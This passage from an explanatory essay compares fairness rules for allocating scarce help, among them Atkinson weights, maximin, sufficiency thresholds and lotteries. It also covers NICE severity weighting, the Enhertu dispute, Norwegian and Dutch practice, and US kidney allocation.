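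It is hard to have an opinion about ε directly. Atkinson's *equally distributed equivalent*, or EDE, makes it easier. It is the level that, if everybody had it, would be exactly as good as the present unequal spread. Shimamoto, Doran and Cookson (2026), in *Public preferences for reducing health inequality in the US*, use it for years of healthy life:

EDE = mean × [average of (*h* ÷ mean)^(1 − ε)]^(1 ÷ (1 − ε))

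When ε is exactly 1, the EDE is the geometric mean. Ana, Ben and Cal have an average level of 43.3. Their EDE is 38.3 when ε is 1 and 33.6 when ε is 2. So somebody with an ε of 2 would accept a fall of nearly 10 points in the average if it made all three equal. A lower ε would suit anybody who thinks that fall is too large.

Atkinson's formula depends on ratios, so it needs a scale with a meaningful zero, which income has but a score for how serious somebody's problem is may not. Adding 100 points to everybody's score would keep the gaps between Ana, Ben and Cal the same, but Ana would not overtake Ben until ε reached 2.4, and Cal would not overtake Ana until ε passed 10.

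This also makes it dangerous to borrow a value of ε from another field. In Shimamoto and colleagues' survey, the richest fifth of Americans have 72 healthy years and the poorest fifth 58. Because those figures are close together, even an ε of 9.13 gives the poorest group only 7.2 times the richest group's weight. The same ε would give Cal more than 90,000 times Ben's weight.

The French economist Serge-Christophe Kolm's version uses absolute differences, with a parameter *a* in place of ε:

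weight ratio = e^(*a* × gap between the levels)

EDE = mean − (1 ÷ *a*) × ln[average of e^(*a* × (mean − *h*))]

With Kolm's weights, Ben comes first when *a* is below about 0.016, Ana from there to about 0.080, and Cal above that. Adding 100 points to every score changes nothing. But the size of the unit now matters. If the scores ran from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 100, *a* would have to be ten times as large for the same result. Kolm's version is probably safer for a score that somebody made up, and Atkinson's for income.

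### The worst-off first

As ε rises, the lowest level counts for more and more, until in the limit nothing else counts. That limit is *maximin*:

maximise the lowest *h*

Cal gets the unit, however little it helps. *Leximin*, which eFAIR approximates for slow requests, also breaks ties by moving on to the second worst-off. Shenoy and Martin cite a statement of leximin in Rawls's 1971 book.

Rawls arrived at maximin through his *difference principle*, which permits inequalities in things like income and wealth only if they benefit the least advantaged. People behind the veil of ignorance choose the terms of their whole lives and cannot choose again if things go badly. In Rawls's view, they also have no basis for assigning probabilities to the positions they might occupy. So he expected them to examine the worst position closely and ask whether they could accept it.

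Harsanyi thought maximin, which judges each option only by its worst possible outcome, was a terrible way to make decisions. In his example, someone must choose between a dull, badly paid job in New York and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. The worst outcome of taking the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, so a person who follows maximin must turn it down, however unlikely a crash is. He also argued that nobody can avoid using probabilities, since a person who looks only at the worst case is in effect acting as though it were nearly certain.

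But Rawls has arguments that don't depend on how people should gamble. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) says that maximin as a standard of fairness and maximin as a rule for uncertain choices are "two very different things". A later defence rests on reciprocity, meaning that people who cooperate should all benefit. Otsuka (2025) explains in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* that Rawls measures this benefit from an equal division of income and wealth. People with more than an equal share can then justify it to the others only if the others also gain. This is a better argument than the one from the veil of ignorance, because it gives the worst-off person a reason that doesn't involve imagining being somebody else.

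The more damaging objection is that the difference principle may direct all the help to someone who barely benefits. Harsanyi imagines one dose of an antibiotic and two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy and would recover fully, while the other has terminal cancer and would live a few months longer. The difference principle appears to require giving the dose to the cancer patient. It would also require a society to spend any amount on a tiny improvement for its worst-off member, even if many others had to go without higher education.

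In the advice line example, Cal gains 0.2 points per unit of effort. If that rate stayed constant, Cal would need 100 units to reach Ana's level of 40, and maximin would give Ana and Ben nothing until then. The same 100 units could raise Ana by 100 points or Ben by 160. Assistants will face this problem often, because some questions stay unanswered however long a model works on them.

Rawls replied that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle", meant for a society's basic institutions, not for how a doctor treats patients. Harsanyi called this defence inept and asked how many people must be involved before moral principles change. He noted that a health service, like a doctor, must decide whether to favour the patients who would benefit most or the most hopelessly ill, and that its decision affects hundreds of thousands of people.

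Harsanyi is right that the number of people involved can't by itself determine which principle applies. But Rawls singled out the basic institutions because they affect people's life chances, not because of their size, and in *Justice as Fairness* he warned that principles for them might not suit private associations or smaller groups. Even where the difference principle applies to AI, as Gabriel argues it sometimes does, it concerns who ends up with income, wealth and the social basis for self-respect. A government could apply the principle to a benefits assistant as a whole by asking whether the poorest claimants do better under its design than under any alternative, but that wouldn't mean the assistant must help claimants in order of poverty.

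Maximin has one practical advantage, which Harsanyi conceded, in that it requires much less information than maximizing total benefit. An operator needs to know who is worst off and whether help would do them any good, but not how much everyone would gain. Harsanyi accepted it as an approximation for problems such as setting tax rates. The economist Kenneth Arrow likewise found that Rawls's position did not differ sharply from a modest form of utilitarianism. But the approximation fails when one person's gain is tiny and another's is large, which is when an operator most needs a rule.

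### Enough for everyone

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt rejected both equality and unlimited priority for the worst-off. In *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987), he argued that each person should have enough, and that whether some have more than others has no moral importance in itself. Suppose ten people each need five units of medicine to survive, and there are only 40 units. If the medicine were shared equally, each would get four units and all ten would die, but giving five units each to eight people would save those eight.

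Advice can work the same way. If a charity can write 300 full answers but spreads that effort across 1,000 people, all 1,000 answers might be too shallow to rely on.

Frankfurt's view suggests a rule that counts only how far people are below some threshold *T*:

minimise the sum of (*T* − *h*) over everybody below *T*

The result depends on where the threshold is. If *T* is 30, only Cal is below it, so Cal gets the unit. If *T* is 50, Cal and Ana are both below it, and Ana gets the unit because giving it to her reduces the total shortfall more. If *T* is 80, everybody is below it, and Ben gets the unit.

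Crisp (2003), in *Equality, priority, and compassion*, argues that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, but only below a threshold at which people have enough. Above it, equal benefits count equally, whoever receives them. He thinks priority comes from compassion, and that compassion runs out at that threshold. He objects that Parfit's view, which gives priority to the worse-off at every level, absurdly implies that a rich person has a stronger claim to a fine wine than someone even richer.

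Any particular threshold is hard to justify, because somebody at 49.9 is hardly different from somebody at 50.1, yet only one of them has a special claim. If a service counts only how many people reach the threshold, its staff can also improve the count by helping those just below it and ignoring people like Cal. The formula above avoids this second problem by also counting partial progress.

Defenders can point out that some thresholds are not arbitrary. A tenant either keeps the home or loses it, and an answer about a court deadline is either right or wrong. A minimum standard for every user, such as a correct deadline and the phone number of a human adviser, therefore seems easier to defend than a threshold on a general score of how well people are doing. Meeting such a minimum often takes little effort, so the assistant can divide most of its effort by some other rule.

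### Small gains to many people

Suppose an assistant could use a block of computing either to prevent one eviction, worth 50 points to the tenant, or to give other users slightly faster answers, worth 0.01 points each. With 5,001 other users, the faster answers produce the larger total benefit. An equity weight raises the number of users needed, but enough small gains still outweigh the eviction. If the tenant's points count ten times as much, 50,001 users are enough, and a popular chatbot has many more than that.

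Many people think that no number of such small gains should be enough. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gave the classic example in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Jones is trapped in a television station's transmitter room and is suffering painful electric shocks. Rescuing him means interrupting a World Cup match that millions are watching. Scanlon thinks the station must rescue him immediately, however many viewers there are. He holds that an action is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any principle permitting it. Each viewer has to object individually, and none of them loses anything comparable to what Jones is suffering.

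If individual complaints can never be combined, though, it is hard to explain why a rescuer should save five lives instead of one. Frances Kamm proposed a middle position in *Morality, Mortality* (1993). If a doctor can save either of two people, and saving the second would also cure a bystander's sore throat, the doctor should not choose the second for that reason. Kamm calls the cure an irrelevant utility, though larger benefits to third parties may still count.

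Alex Voorhoeve turned this idea into a rule in *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014). A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim that competes with it. One then adds up each group's relevant claims and helps the group with the largest total. He sets the cut-off by asking whether a person could reasonably put their own smaller interest ahead of a stranger's larger one. A person may perhaps save their own legs instead of a stranger's life, but may not let a stranger die to avoid a headache.

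The rule has an odd consequence. Suppose a claim is relevant if it is at least 15% as strong as the strongest competing claim, and an operator can help only one of these groups:

| Group | Strength of each claim | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 person facing eviction | 100 | 100 |
| 6 people with benefits stopped | 20 | 120 |
| 31 people stuck on a form | 4 | 124 |

When all three groups are waiting, the form-fillers' claims are irrelevant beside the eviction, and the six people with stopped benefits win. If the person facing eviction drops out, the strongest remaining claim is 20, so the form-fillers become relevant and win with 124. The winner changes even though the person who left was not going to get the help.

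Defenders can reply that a claim's relevance depends on which claims it competes with, so the right answer may change when the competing claims do. That may be acceptable in ethics, but it is awkward for software that re-sorts a queue every few seconds. An operator could get most of the benefit more simply by reserving some effort for serious cases, however many minor requests arrive.

### Lotteries

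John Taurek went much further than Scanlon, arguing in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977) that a rescuer who can save either one stranger or five should toss a coin. Parfit's *Innumerate Ethics* (1978) examines an argument Taurek used to reach this conclusion. Suppose a rescuer can save either X's life or Y's arm. Taurek thinks that Y would be permitted to save the arm if the choice were Y's, and that the rescuer's duty must be the same as Y's. It follows that the rescuer has no duty to save X's life.

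Parfit rejects the second premise. He argues that Y may have a special permission to protect Y's own arm, which a stranger does not share. An assistant dividing its effort among users is in the stranger's position because it has nothing of its own at stake. Few philosophers have accepted Taurek's conclusion, but his coin toss gives each person an equal chance, which a majority vote would not.

John Broome gave lotteries a more modest role in *Fairness* (1990). He argued that some reasons for giving a person something are *claims*, meaning duties owed to that person, and that fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. When several people have claims to a good that can't be divided, a lottery can give each of them a chance at it, which is a partial substitute for the good itself. But he thought that when fairness would sacrifice too much total benefit, the good should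 go to whoever would gain most.

If we measured the strength of Ana's, Ben's and Cal's claims by their weighted gains when ε is 1, a weighted lottery would give Ana a 43% chance, Ben 40% and Cal 17%. The expected gain would be about 1.1 points, compared with 1.6 if Ben got the unit for certain, which is a large loss for a single unit. But Ana's claim is only about 9% stronger than Ben's, and the scores behind it are surely less accurate than that, so it would be hard to tell Ben that his claim was clearly weaker. A lottery makes most sense for near-ties like this one and least sense when one claim is much stronger, such as when one person faces eviction and another wants a holiday itinerary.

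Lotteries also remove the incentive to exaggerate. If an advice line ranked people only by how urgent they said their problem was, everybody would soon claim extreme urgency. Elokda, Censi and colleagues (2025), in *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies*, explain a related theorem that the economist Aanund Hylland proved in 1980. It covers rules that choose among at least three possible outcomes using only what people report about their own preferences. If nobody can gain by lying, and the rule never picks an outcome when another would make somebody better off and nobody worse off, then the rule must be a *random dictatorship*, which means drawing a name and doing what that person wants most.

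The theorem does not apply if an operator uses other evidence, such as the date on a court letter. Elokda and colleagues suggest another solution for people who use a service repeatedly. Each user gets tokens that they cannot buy or sell, and bids them for priority. The winners spend tokens, which the system shares among all users, so those who wait have more to bid later. This would remove the advantage that richer users have when bidding with money. But it would not suit somebody like Cal, who may use the service only once, in an emergency.

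### The price of fairness

All of these rules except the plain sum can reduce the total benefit. Dimitris Bertsimas, Vivek Farias and Nikolaos Trichakis worked out how large the loss can be in *The Price of Fairness* (2011). They define the price as the share of the largest possible total that a fair division gives up:

price of fairness = (largest total − total under the fair rule) ÷ largest total

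In an invented example, a charity has one debt adviser and one housing adviser, each available for an hour. The first client needs only the debt adviser, the second needs only the housing adviser, and the third needs equal time with both. For any client, a full hour with each adviser they need is worth 1 point, and half an hour is worth half a point. The largest possible total is 2 points, with an hour each for the first two clients and nothing for the third. Maximin gives every client half an hour with each adviser they need, for a total of 1.5 points, which is 25% less.

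Bertsimas and colleagues also studied *proportional fairness*, which maximises the product of everyone's benefits. This is the same as Atkinson's rule with an ε of 1. Elokda and colleagues favour it for resources that people share repeatedly. In the example, proportional fairness gives the third client 20 minutes and the other two 40 minutes each. The total benefit is 1.67, about 17% below the maximum.

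The paper proves limits on how high the price can go. The limits hold when everybody could reach the same maximum benefit if they had all the resources, and when any mixture of two possible divisions is also possible:

proportional fairness: price ≤ 1 − (2√*n* − 1) ÷ *n*

maximin: price ≤ 1 − 4*n* ÷ (*n* + 1)²

| People | Highest price, proportional fairness | Highest price, maximin |
|---|---|---|
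| 3 | 18% | 25% |
| 10 | 47% | 67% |
| 100 | 81% | 96% |
| 1,000 | 94% | 99.6% |

These limits are reassuring for small groups, but with 1,000 people they guarantee almost nothing, because a few hundred people who each need every adviser at once could use up time that would have helped hundreds of others. These are worst cases, and a real service may lose far less total benefit. If everybody needed the same help and gained equally from it, equal shares would not reduce total benefit.

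An operator therefore has to calculate the loss in total benefit from its own figures and be clear about which total it is using. Giving the spare unit to Ana instead of Ben loses 0.6 of a possible gain of 1.6 points, or 37.5%, and giving it to Cal loses 87.5%. As shares of the three people's combined level of 131.6 points, the same losses are 0.5% and 1.1%.

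## How do health systems give extra weight to the severely ill?

When NICE judges whether a drug is worth its price, it multiplies the health gains of severely ill patients by 1.2 or 1.7, but it gives no extra weight to the gains of poor patients. Norway and the Netherlands also favour the severely ill, but they use different measures of severity, which can rank the same two patients in opposite orders.

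### The price of a QALY

NICE first works out what a new treatment costs, compared with current care, for each QALY it adds:

cost per QALY = extra cost ÷ extra QALYs

NICE gives the example of a treatment that costs £10,000 more than current care and raises a patient's quality of life from 0.5 to 1 for a year. That adds half a QALY, so the cost per QALY is £20,000.

NICE then compares this figure with a *threshold*, the range of costs per QALY that it normally accepts. The range was £20,000 to £30,000 for years, until a government decision raised it to £25,000 to £35,000 in April 2026 (NICE, 2026). Above the bottom of the range, committees are more cautious when the evidence is uncertain. Once NICE recommends a drug, the NHS must by law pay for it out of its existing budget.

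### How NICE measures severity

*Shortfall* is the future health that patients lose to a disease under current NHS care, compared with other people of the same age and sex. Wailoo (2024), in *A Guide to Calculating Severity Shortfall for NICE Evaluations*, sets out two versions:

absolute shortfall = QALYs expected without the disease − QALYs expected with it

proportional shortfall = absolute shortfall ÷ QALYs expected without the disease

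NICE discounts future QALYs by 3.5% a year, so a healthy year counts for less the further away it is. It then uses whichever version gives the higher weight. The last column multiplies the new threshold by each weight:

| Weight | Absolute shortfall | Proportional shortfall | Acceptable cost per unweighted QALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 12 | Under 0.85 | £25,000–£35,000 |
| 1.2 | 12 to 18 | 0.85 to 0.95 | £30,000–£42,000 |
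| 1.7 | 18 or more | 0.95 or more | £42,500–£59,500 |

Wailoo's guide, updated in September 2026, works through a group of patients with an average age of 62, a third of them women. Without their disease they could expect 12.69 QALYs after discounting. Suppose they have a cancer that leaves them 1.50 QALYs under current care (this cancer and the drug for it are invented):

absolute shortfall = 12.69 − 1.50 = 11.19

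proportional shortfall = 11.19 ÷ 12.69 = 0.88

The absolute shortfall is too small to qualify for extra weight, but the proportional shortfall qualifies for a weight of 1.2. If a new drug adds 0.80 QALYs and costs £32,000 more than current care, it costs £40,000 per QALY, which is normally too expensive. With the weight, the 0.80 QALYs count as 0.96, so the cost per QALY falls to £33,333, which is within the range.

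Absolute shortfall favours the young, who have more health to lose. These 62-year-olds have only 12.69 QALYs to lose, so their shortfall could not reach 18 QALYs even if the disease killed them at once. Older patients can still qualify under proportional shortfall if they lose nearly all the health they have left.

### The jump at a cut-off

The weight rises in steps as severity increases. If the cancer left those patients 0.64 QALYs, their proportional shortfall would be just under 0.95 and the weight would be 1.2, but if it left them 0.63, the weight would be 1.7. That difference of less than four days in full health would raise the most NICE would normally accept per QALY from £42,000 to £59,500.

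Some real drugs are this close to the cutoff. NICE gets its quality-of-life scores from a questionnaire called the EQ-5D, and in August 2026 it adopted a new set of values for the answers. Wailoo, Biz and Hernández Alava (2026), in *What is the impact of EQ-5D-5L vs 3L on NICE Severity Weights?*, estimated beforehand how the change would affect 57 past decisions. For regorafenib, a drug for advanced bowel cancer, they estimated that the proportional shortfall would fall from 0.953 to 0.948, reducing the weight from 1.7 to 1.2 even though the patients were just as ill. The weight for nusinersen, used for a later-onset form of the muscle-wasting disease spinal muscular atrophy, would also fall from 1.7 to 1.2, because its absolute shortfall would drop from 18.6 to 14.8.

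Those were the only two decisions in which the overall weight changed. The bands are wide, so most errors and revisions make no difference, which helps a committee working with uncertain estimates. But near a cut-off, a difference in the third decimal place can change a drug's weight substantially. A sliding scale, such as Atkinson's formula, would avoid these jumps, but every small dispute about the data would then affect the weight slightly.

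### What other patients give up

Suppose NICE accepts a drug with a severity weight of 1.7 at £59,500 per QALY. At £35,000 per QALY, the same money would have bought 1.7 QALYs for patients with milder diseases, so NICE treats one QALY for the severely ill as equal to 1.7 for others.

The real loss is probably larger, because the NHS produces many of its QALYs for less than the threshold. In *Methods for the Estimation of the NICE Cost-Effectiveness Threshold* (2015), the economist Karl Claxton and colleagues estimated that the NHS produced an extra QALY for roughly every £13,000 it spent, in 2008 money. If inflation has raised that to roughly £20,000, other patients lose about three QALYs when the NHS spends £59,500 on a drug. But they also lose 1.75 QALYs for each one added by a drug with no severity weight, accepted at £35,000 per QALY. A good part of the loss therefore comes from the threshold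 rather than the weight.

NICE does not know which patients bear these losses. Some of them could be severely ill too.

### From the end of life to severity

NICE's 2009 rule gave a weight of up to 1.7 to drugs for people who normally had less than two years to live, if the drug was likely to add at least three months. The rule didn't cover someone with decades of severe pain ahead. According to NICE's *Review of the implementation of the severity modifier* (2024), an earlier evidence review had found little sign that the public valued life-extending treatment at the end of life above other treatment. It found better evidence that the public supported helping people with severe conditions in general, and in January 2022 NICE switched to the *severity modifier*, which uses the weights of 1.2 and 1.7.

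NICE wanted the new rule to displace no more of other patients' care than the old one had. A higher average weight would have displaced more, and NICE cannot make its methods more expensive without the agreement of the Department of Health and Social Care. It therefore reviewed 364 decisions from 2011 to 2019 and chose cut-offs and weights that would have given almost the same average weight, 1.119 instead of 1.125. Because the new rule spread almost the same amount of extra weight over more diseases, most drugs for dying cancer patients had to get less of it.

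That is what happened in the first 91 decisions for which NICE had the necessary data, up to July 2024:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 1.2 | Weight 1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would have met the end-of-life rule (22) | 1 | 14 | 7 |
| Would not have met it (69) | 58 | 8 | 3 |

NICE applied extra weight in 32 of the 91 decisions, or 35%, compared with 18% under the old rule. The treatments that newly qualified included drugs for cystic fibrosis and hepatitis D. The average weight was 1.125, almost the same as the historical 1.122.

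NICE also estimated that the old rule would have given these 91 decisions an average weight of 1.169, though it thinks this is more likely too high than too low. If the estimate is right, the drugs got about a quarter less extra weight than they would have under the old rule. The severity modifier therefore looks neutral compared with past decisions, but less generous than the old rule for the drugs it was applied to. The averages also count every decision equally, however many patients it covers, so they don't prove that the cost to the NHS stayed the same.

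*A NICE Idea?*, by Foster, Debs and Kelly, used a wider base and found a much lower rate of use, with the modifier applied in 31 of 290 completed appraisals (11%) from February 2022 to March 2025. Their count includes appraisals that began under the old rule. NICE left out appraisals that compared only costs, and it counted several decisions separately within some appraisals. Cancer drugs still received extra weight more often, in 17% of appraisals compared with 4% for other drugs.

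### The dispute over Enhertu

In 2024 NICE refused Enhertu for a type of incurable breast cancer known as HER2-low. Stakeholders had asked for a higher severity weight. According to NICE's *Committee discussion*, both the company's estimate of shortfall and the independent assessors' estimate led to 1.2, and the committee held that the rules left it no room to choose another figure. Even with that weight, the cost was well above £30,000 per QALY. (The exact figure is confidential.)

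Enhertu's makers, AstraZeneca and Daiichi Sankyo, complained that NICE had wrongly classed the disease as medium severity, according to pharmaphorum's *NICE blocks Enhertu use after pricing talks break down*. AstraZeneca's UK president blamed "the rigid application of a flawed methodology", pharmaphorum's *Surprise Enhertu rejection follows NICE process change* reports. The ABPI, the industry's trade association, argued more generally in *Understanding medicines access* that some patients with late-stage disease may go without life-extending drugs if NICE insists that the new rule must cost no more than the old one.

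NICE replied that the problem was the price. It had recommended the previous 21 breast cancer treatments it assessed, including one approved under the same severity rules a few months earlier. It had also recommended the treatment in 17 of the 22 appraisals that used a severity weight. In the later set of 91 decisions, NICE recommended the treatment in 20 of the 22 that would have met the end-of-life rule.

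The industry is right that these drugs now get less weight, although most were still approved, as NICE points out. But approval rates don't show how large the weight should be, because companies can cut their prices to get a drug approved. Some of the benefit of a higher weight could therefore go to the companies, since a manufacturer has less reason to offer a discount if NICE will accept £59,500 per QALY instead of £42,000.

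NICE reversed its decision in September 2026, making about 1,000 patients in England eligible for a drug that extends life by around seven months. pharmaphorum's *NICE finally backs Enhertu for HER2-low breast cancer* (2026) attributes the reversal to the higher threshold and the new quality-of-life values. With a weight of 1.2, the higher threshold raised the limit from £36,000 to £42,000 per unweighted QALY. A weight of 1.7 under the old threshold would have raised it to £51,000. However, the higher threshold also raised the limit for every other new drug, including those for mild diseases.

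The chief executive of the charity Breast Cancer Now said that thousands of people had missed out since 2024 and that many had died. No charity can name the patients who would have lost care if NICE had approved the treatment at its original price, so the two losses are hard to compare in public.

NICE has described its choice of weights as pragmatic, since nobody had good evidence of how much extra weight the public wanted. NICE and the Department of Health and Social Care have now commissioned a larger survey of public preferences. According to NICE's *Questions from the public* (2026), the main phase began in January 2026 and the final report is due by the end of 2027. One recommendation from NICE's earlier public dialogue was to test whether the weights 1, 1.2 and 1.7 match what people value.

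### Severity counts but poverty does not

NICE usually gives every QALY equal weight. Severe illness is one of the few exceptions, but social disadvantage is not. NICE's *Support document* (2025) tells companies not to weight costs or benefits by the social characteristics of the people affected. It specifically excludes formulas with a parameter for inequality aversion, so companies cannot use Atkinson's formula to count a fairer spread of health as extra QALYs.

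Companies may still show how a drug would affect different groups, using *distributional cost-effectiveness analysis*. They divide the population into fifths by how deprived their areas are and estimate how many QALYs each fifth would gain. They then subtract the QALYs each fifth would lose because the NHS spent the money on this drug. NICE assumes by default that the losses fall equally on all five groups. Companies must also show what happens if poorer groups lose more, with the most deprived fifth bearing up to 24% of the losses and the least deprived 16%.

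Imagine a drug that adds 1,000 QALYs, mostly in poorer areas, and displaces 900:

| Fifth of the population | QALYs gained | Net gain, equal losses | Net gain, unequal losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most deprived | 280 | 100 | 64 |
| Second | 230 | 50 | 32 |
| Third | 200 | 20 | 20 |
| Fourth | 160 | −20 | −2 |
| Least deprived | 130 | −50 | −14 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |

The total is the same either way, but the benefit to the most deprived fifth depends heavily on who loses the displaced care, which NICE doesn't know. A committee that sees such a table may use its discretion to accept a higher cost per QALY, but no rule specifies how much higher.

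Committees had already considered such analyses before these rules came out, in appraisals of exa-cel, a treatment for the blood disorders sickle cell disease and beta-thalassaemia. They considered only two more between May 2025 and July 2026, according to NICE's *Monitoring and implementation of the health inequalities modular update* (2026). One was for pembrolizumab, a treatment for cervical cancer, which is more common and kills more people in deprived areas. The committee criticised the analysis but accepted that the drug could reduce inequality, and said this could affect the cost it would accept. The other was for zanidatamab, a treatment for cancer of the bile ducts and gallbladder. The committee found little difference between rich and poor areas and concluded the effect on inequality would be negligible.

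There are practical arguments for leaving poverty out of the calculation. EEPRU, a university research unit that advises on health economics, is studying whether weights for both severity and disadvantage would count the same thing twice. Its example is a hepatitis D drug that received a severity weight. The disease is more common among people of Black African family background, so a second weight would have favoured many of the same patients again. And because NICE approves a drug for everybody with a given condition, a poverty weight for diseases common in poor areas would also favour the rich people who have them.

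The risk of double counting is a good reason to measure the overlap before setting a second weight, but a weaker reason not to set one. A severity weight doesn't help a poor patient whose disease falls just below the cut-off. Relying on discretion also gives a charity for patients in deprived areas no published figure to dispute, whereas the campaigners for Enhertu had one.

Poorer patients may get a little extra weight by accident. Wailoo points out that NICE compares patients with the general population, which has a higher life expectancy than people in poverty. A disease that mainly affects poor people therefore looks more severe than it is, because NICE counts some healthy years that they would have lost even without the disease.

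### Norway and the Netherlands

Norway ranks treatments by their benefit, their cost and the severity of the disease. It measures severity by absolute shortfall, the number of healthy years patients lose to the disease, without discounting future years. In 2015 a working group led by the health economist Jon Magnussen proposed six classes of severity. Norway's health service would pay up to 275,000 kroner per QALY when patients lose fewer than four healthy years, rising to 825,000 kroner when they lose 20 or more, so the most severe class would get three times the weight of the least severe. The government adopted absolute shortfall but did not bind decision-makers to the proposed amounts.

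The Dutch National Health Care Institute measures severity by proportional shortfall, the share of their remaining health that patients lose. Its reference values from 2015 allow up to €20,000 per QALY for losses between 10% and about 40%, €50,000 for losses up to about 70%, and €80,000 for larger losses.

Two hypothetical patients, one of them a child, illustrate how much the choice matters. The English weights are calculated on the assumption that each patient's losses are spread evenly over their remaining life, and discounting then reduces the child's loss to about 7 QALYs.

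| | Child aged 10 | Person aged 80 |
|---|---|---|
| QALYs expected without the disease | 70 | 7 |
| QALYs lost | 20 | 6 |
| Proportional shortfall | 0.29 | 0.86 |
| Norway, proposed weight | 3 | 1.4 |
| Netherlands, limit per QALY | €20,000 | €80,000 |
| England, weight | 1 | 1.2 |

Norway and the Netherlands both claim to favour the more severely ill, but the Norwegian scale gives the child about twice the weight of the 80-year-old, while the Dutch scale gives the 80-year-old four times the limit of the child. The scales differ on whether losing 20 good years is worse than losing nearly all the good years one has left.

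### Disabled patients

Critics have long argued that plain QALYs discriminate against disabled people. The philosopher John Harris gave the classic statement in *QALYfying the Value of Life* (1987). A drug that adds ten years of life adds 9 QALYs for people with a quality score of 0.9, but only 6 for people whose permanent disability lowers their score to 0.6. Harris called this *double jeopardy* because people who have already had the bad luck to be disabled then have a weaker claim to life-saving treatment.

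NICE does not rank individual patients, so a wheelchair user with breast cancer can get Enhertu on the same terms as anyone else. The objection still applies when the disabling condition is the one being treated, as with spinal muscular atrophy. If a drug extends patients' lives but leaves them disabled, NICE counts the extra years at a reduced value. The severity modifier can make up for this if the weight is high enough. In a case like Harris's, where 6 QALYs are compared with 9, a weight of 1.7 would raise the 6 to 10.2, but a weight of 1.2 would raise it only to 7.2.

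Since 2010, American law has barred Medicare, the public insurance programme for older and disabled people, from using cost per quality-adjusted life year (QALY) as a threshold for coverage.

Counting every year of life as a full year, whatever the person's health, would be a simple remedy, but it would disadvantage disabled people who want treatment for their disability. If life with paralysis already scores 1, a cure for paralysis adds nothing. Health economists call this the *QALY trap*. Assessors can avoid it by giving added years the same value for everyone and crediting improvements in quality of life separately. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, an American organisation that assesses drugs, publishes a measure like this alongside QALYs. However, this measure does not distinguish a drug that adds healthy years from one that adds the same number of years in severe pain.

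England's new quality-of-life values involve a milder version of the same trade-off. They move most scores closer to 1, so an extra year in poor health counts for more and relieving poor health counts for less. In the sample described in NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update*, cancer drugs became more cost-effective, while non-cancer drugs that improve quality of life without extending life became less cost-effective.

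### A fair innings

All three countries look only at the health a patient stands to lose from now on. The economist Alan Williams argued in *Intergenerational Equity* (1997) that they should look at whole lives. In his view everybody is entitled to a *fair innings*, a normal lifetime's worth of health. Those who will fall short of it have a stronger claim to further health gains, and those who have already passed it have a weaker one:

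lifetime health = QALYs lived so far + QALYs still expected

The child in the table has lived 10 QALYs and can expect 50 more with the disease, a total of 60. The 80-year-old might have lived 68 and have 1 left, a total of 69. A 40-year-old who has lived with a disability scored at 0.6 since birth, and can expect 35 more years with it, has a total of 45. Under Williams's argument, the disabled person would come first, the child second and the 80-year-old last.

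This answers part of Harris's objection, because years of poor health strengthen a person's claim. It would also do what NICE now forbids. Poorer people can expect fewer healthy years over their lives, and Williams applied the argument to differences between social classes.

The main objection is that it discriminates against the old. A woman of 85 suffers as much as a man of 30 with the same severe pain, and her past good health does not relieve it. Williams, who was about 70 when the article came out, thought it fair that older people should give something up, but many people disagree. In 2014 a Norwegian commission led by the physician and ethicist Ole Frithjof Norheim proposed measuring health loss over the whole lifetime. After heavy criticism, including that this was unfair to older patients, the government chose absolute shortfall, which counts only future health.

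## How do kidney allocation rules balance years of life gained against fairness?

A donated kidney can go to only one person, and everyone else who could have used it has to keep waiting. US law forbids buying a kidney. A computer ranks the compatible candidates for each kidney, so there is usually a particular person who would have been next. This makes kidneys a clearer case than drug budgets, where the patients who lose out are anonymous.

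The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) writes the US allocation rules, and the law gives it aims that can conflict. The National Academies' *Realizing the Promise of Equity in the Organ Transplantation System* (2022) cites a federal regulation that requires OPTN to design its policies "to achieve the best use of donated organs". Temple (2025), in *Update on the Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025*, lists other duties under the same regulation, including equitable allocation, avoiding waste and promoting patients' access to transplants. The rules may consider where a candidate lives only as far as those duties require.

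### Tissue matching and waiting time

Under the early national rules, candidates earned points mainly for waiting time and tissue matching. The immune system uses proteins called HLA to recognise foreign tissue, so a kidney tends to last longer when the donor's and recipient's HLA proteins are alike. According to Temple, compared with recipients who had two mismatches in DR, one group of these proteins, those with one mismatch had a 10.7% lower risk of losing the kidney, and those with none had a 15.4% lower risk.

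Matching therefore adds years of life, but points for matching favoured white candidates, because HLA types differ between ethnic groups and most donors were white. McKinney (2025) notes in *Access to Transplant for African American and Latino Patients* that Black Americans are over-represented on the waiting list and wait longer.

In *Effect of Changing the Priority for HLA Matching on the Rates and Outcomes of Kidney Transplantation in Minority Groups*, Roberts, Wolfe and colleagues (2004) estimated that dropping the points for matching one group of proteins, HLA-B, would move 166 transplants from white to non-white patients. Non-white patients would receive 6.3% more transplants, and the rate of kidney loss would rise by about 2%. OPTN dropped those points in 2003, which looks like a worthwhile trade-off if the estimate was right.

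Waiting time is appealing because everyone earns it at the same rate. But until 2014 it normally began when a hospital put the patient on the list, so people who reached a specialist late lost months or years of credit. It also doesn't account for how long a kidney will last or how long its recipient will live. A 75-year-old could get a kidney that would work for decades, while a 25-year-old could get one that soon failed and have to rejoin the queue.

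### The plan to rank people by life years gained

In the 2000s OPTN's kidney committee considered a much more direct form of efficiency. Wolfe, McCullough and colleagues (2008) set out the measure in *Calculating Life Years from Transplant*:

life years from transplant = expected life with the transplant − expected life without it

A year on dialysis counted as 0.8 of a year with a working kidney, so the measure resembles a QALY. The committee's draft combined it with time on dialysis. For the very best kidneys, life years gained had a weight of 0.8 and years on dialysis a weight of 0.2. The balance shifted as kidney quality fell, and for the worst kidneys only time on dialysis counted. (There were also points for patients who are hard to match.)

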